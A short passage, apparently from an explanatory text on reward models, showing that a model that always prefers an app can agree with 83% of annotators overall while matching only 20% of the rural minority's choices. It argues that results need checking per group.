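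With any remedy, a developer would have to check the results separately for each group. In the pool of 900 urban and 100 rural annotators, a reward model that always preferred the app would agree with 83% of all choices, which looks respectable, but with 90% of the urban choices and only 20% of the rural ones.
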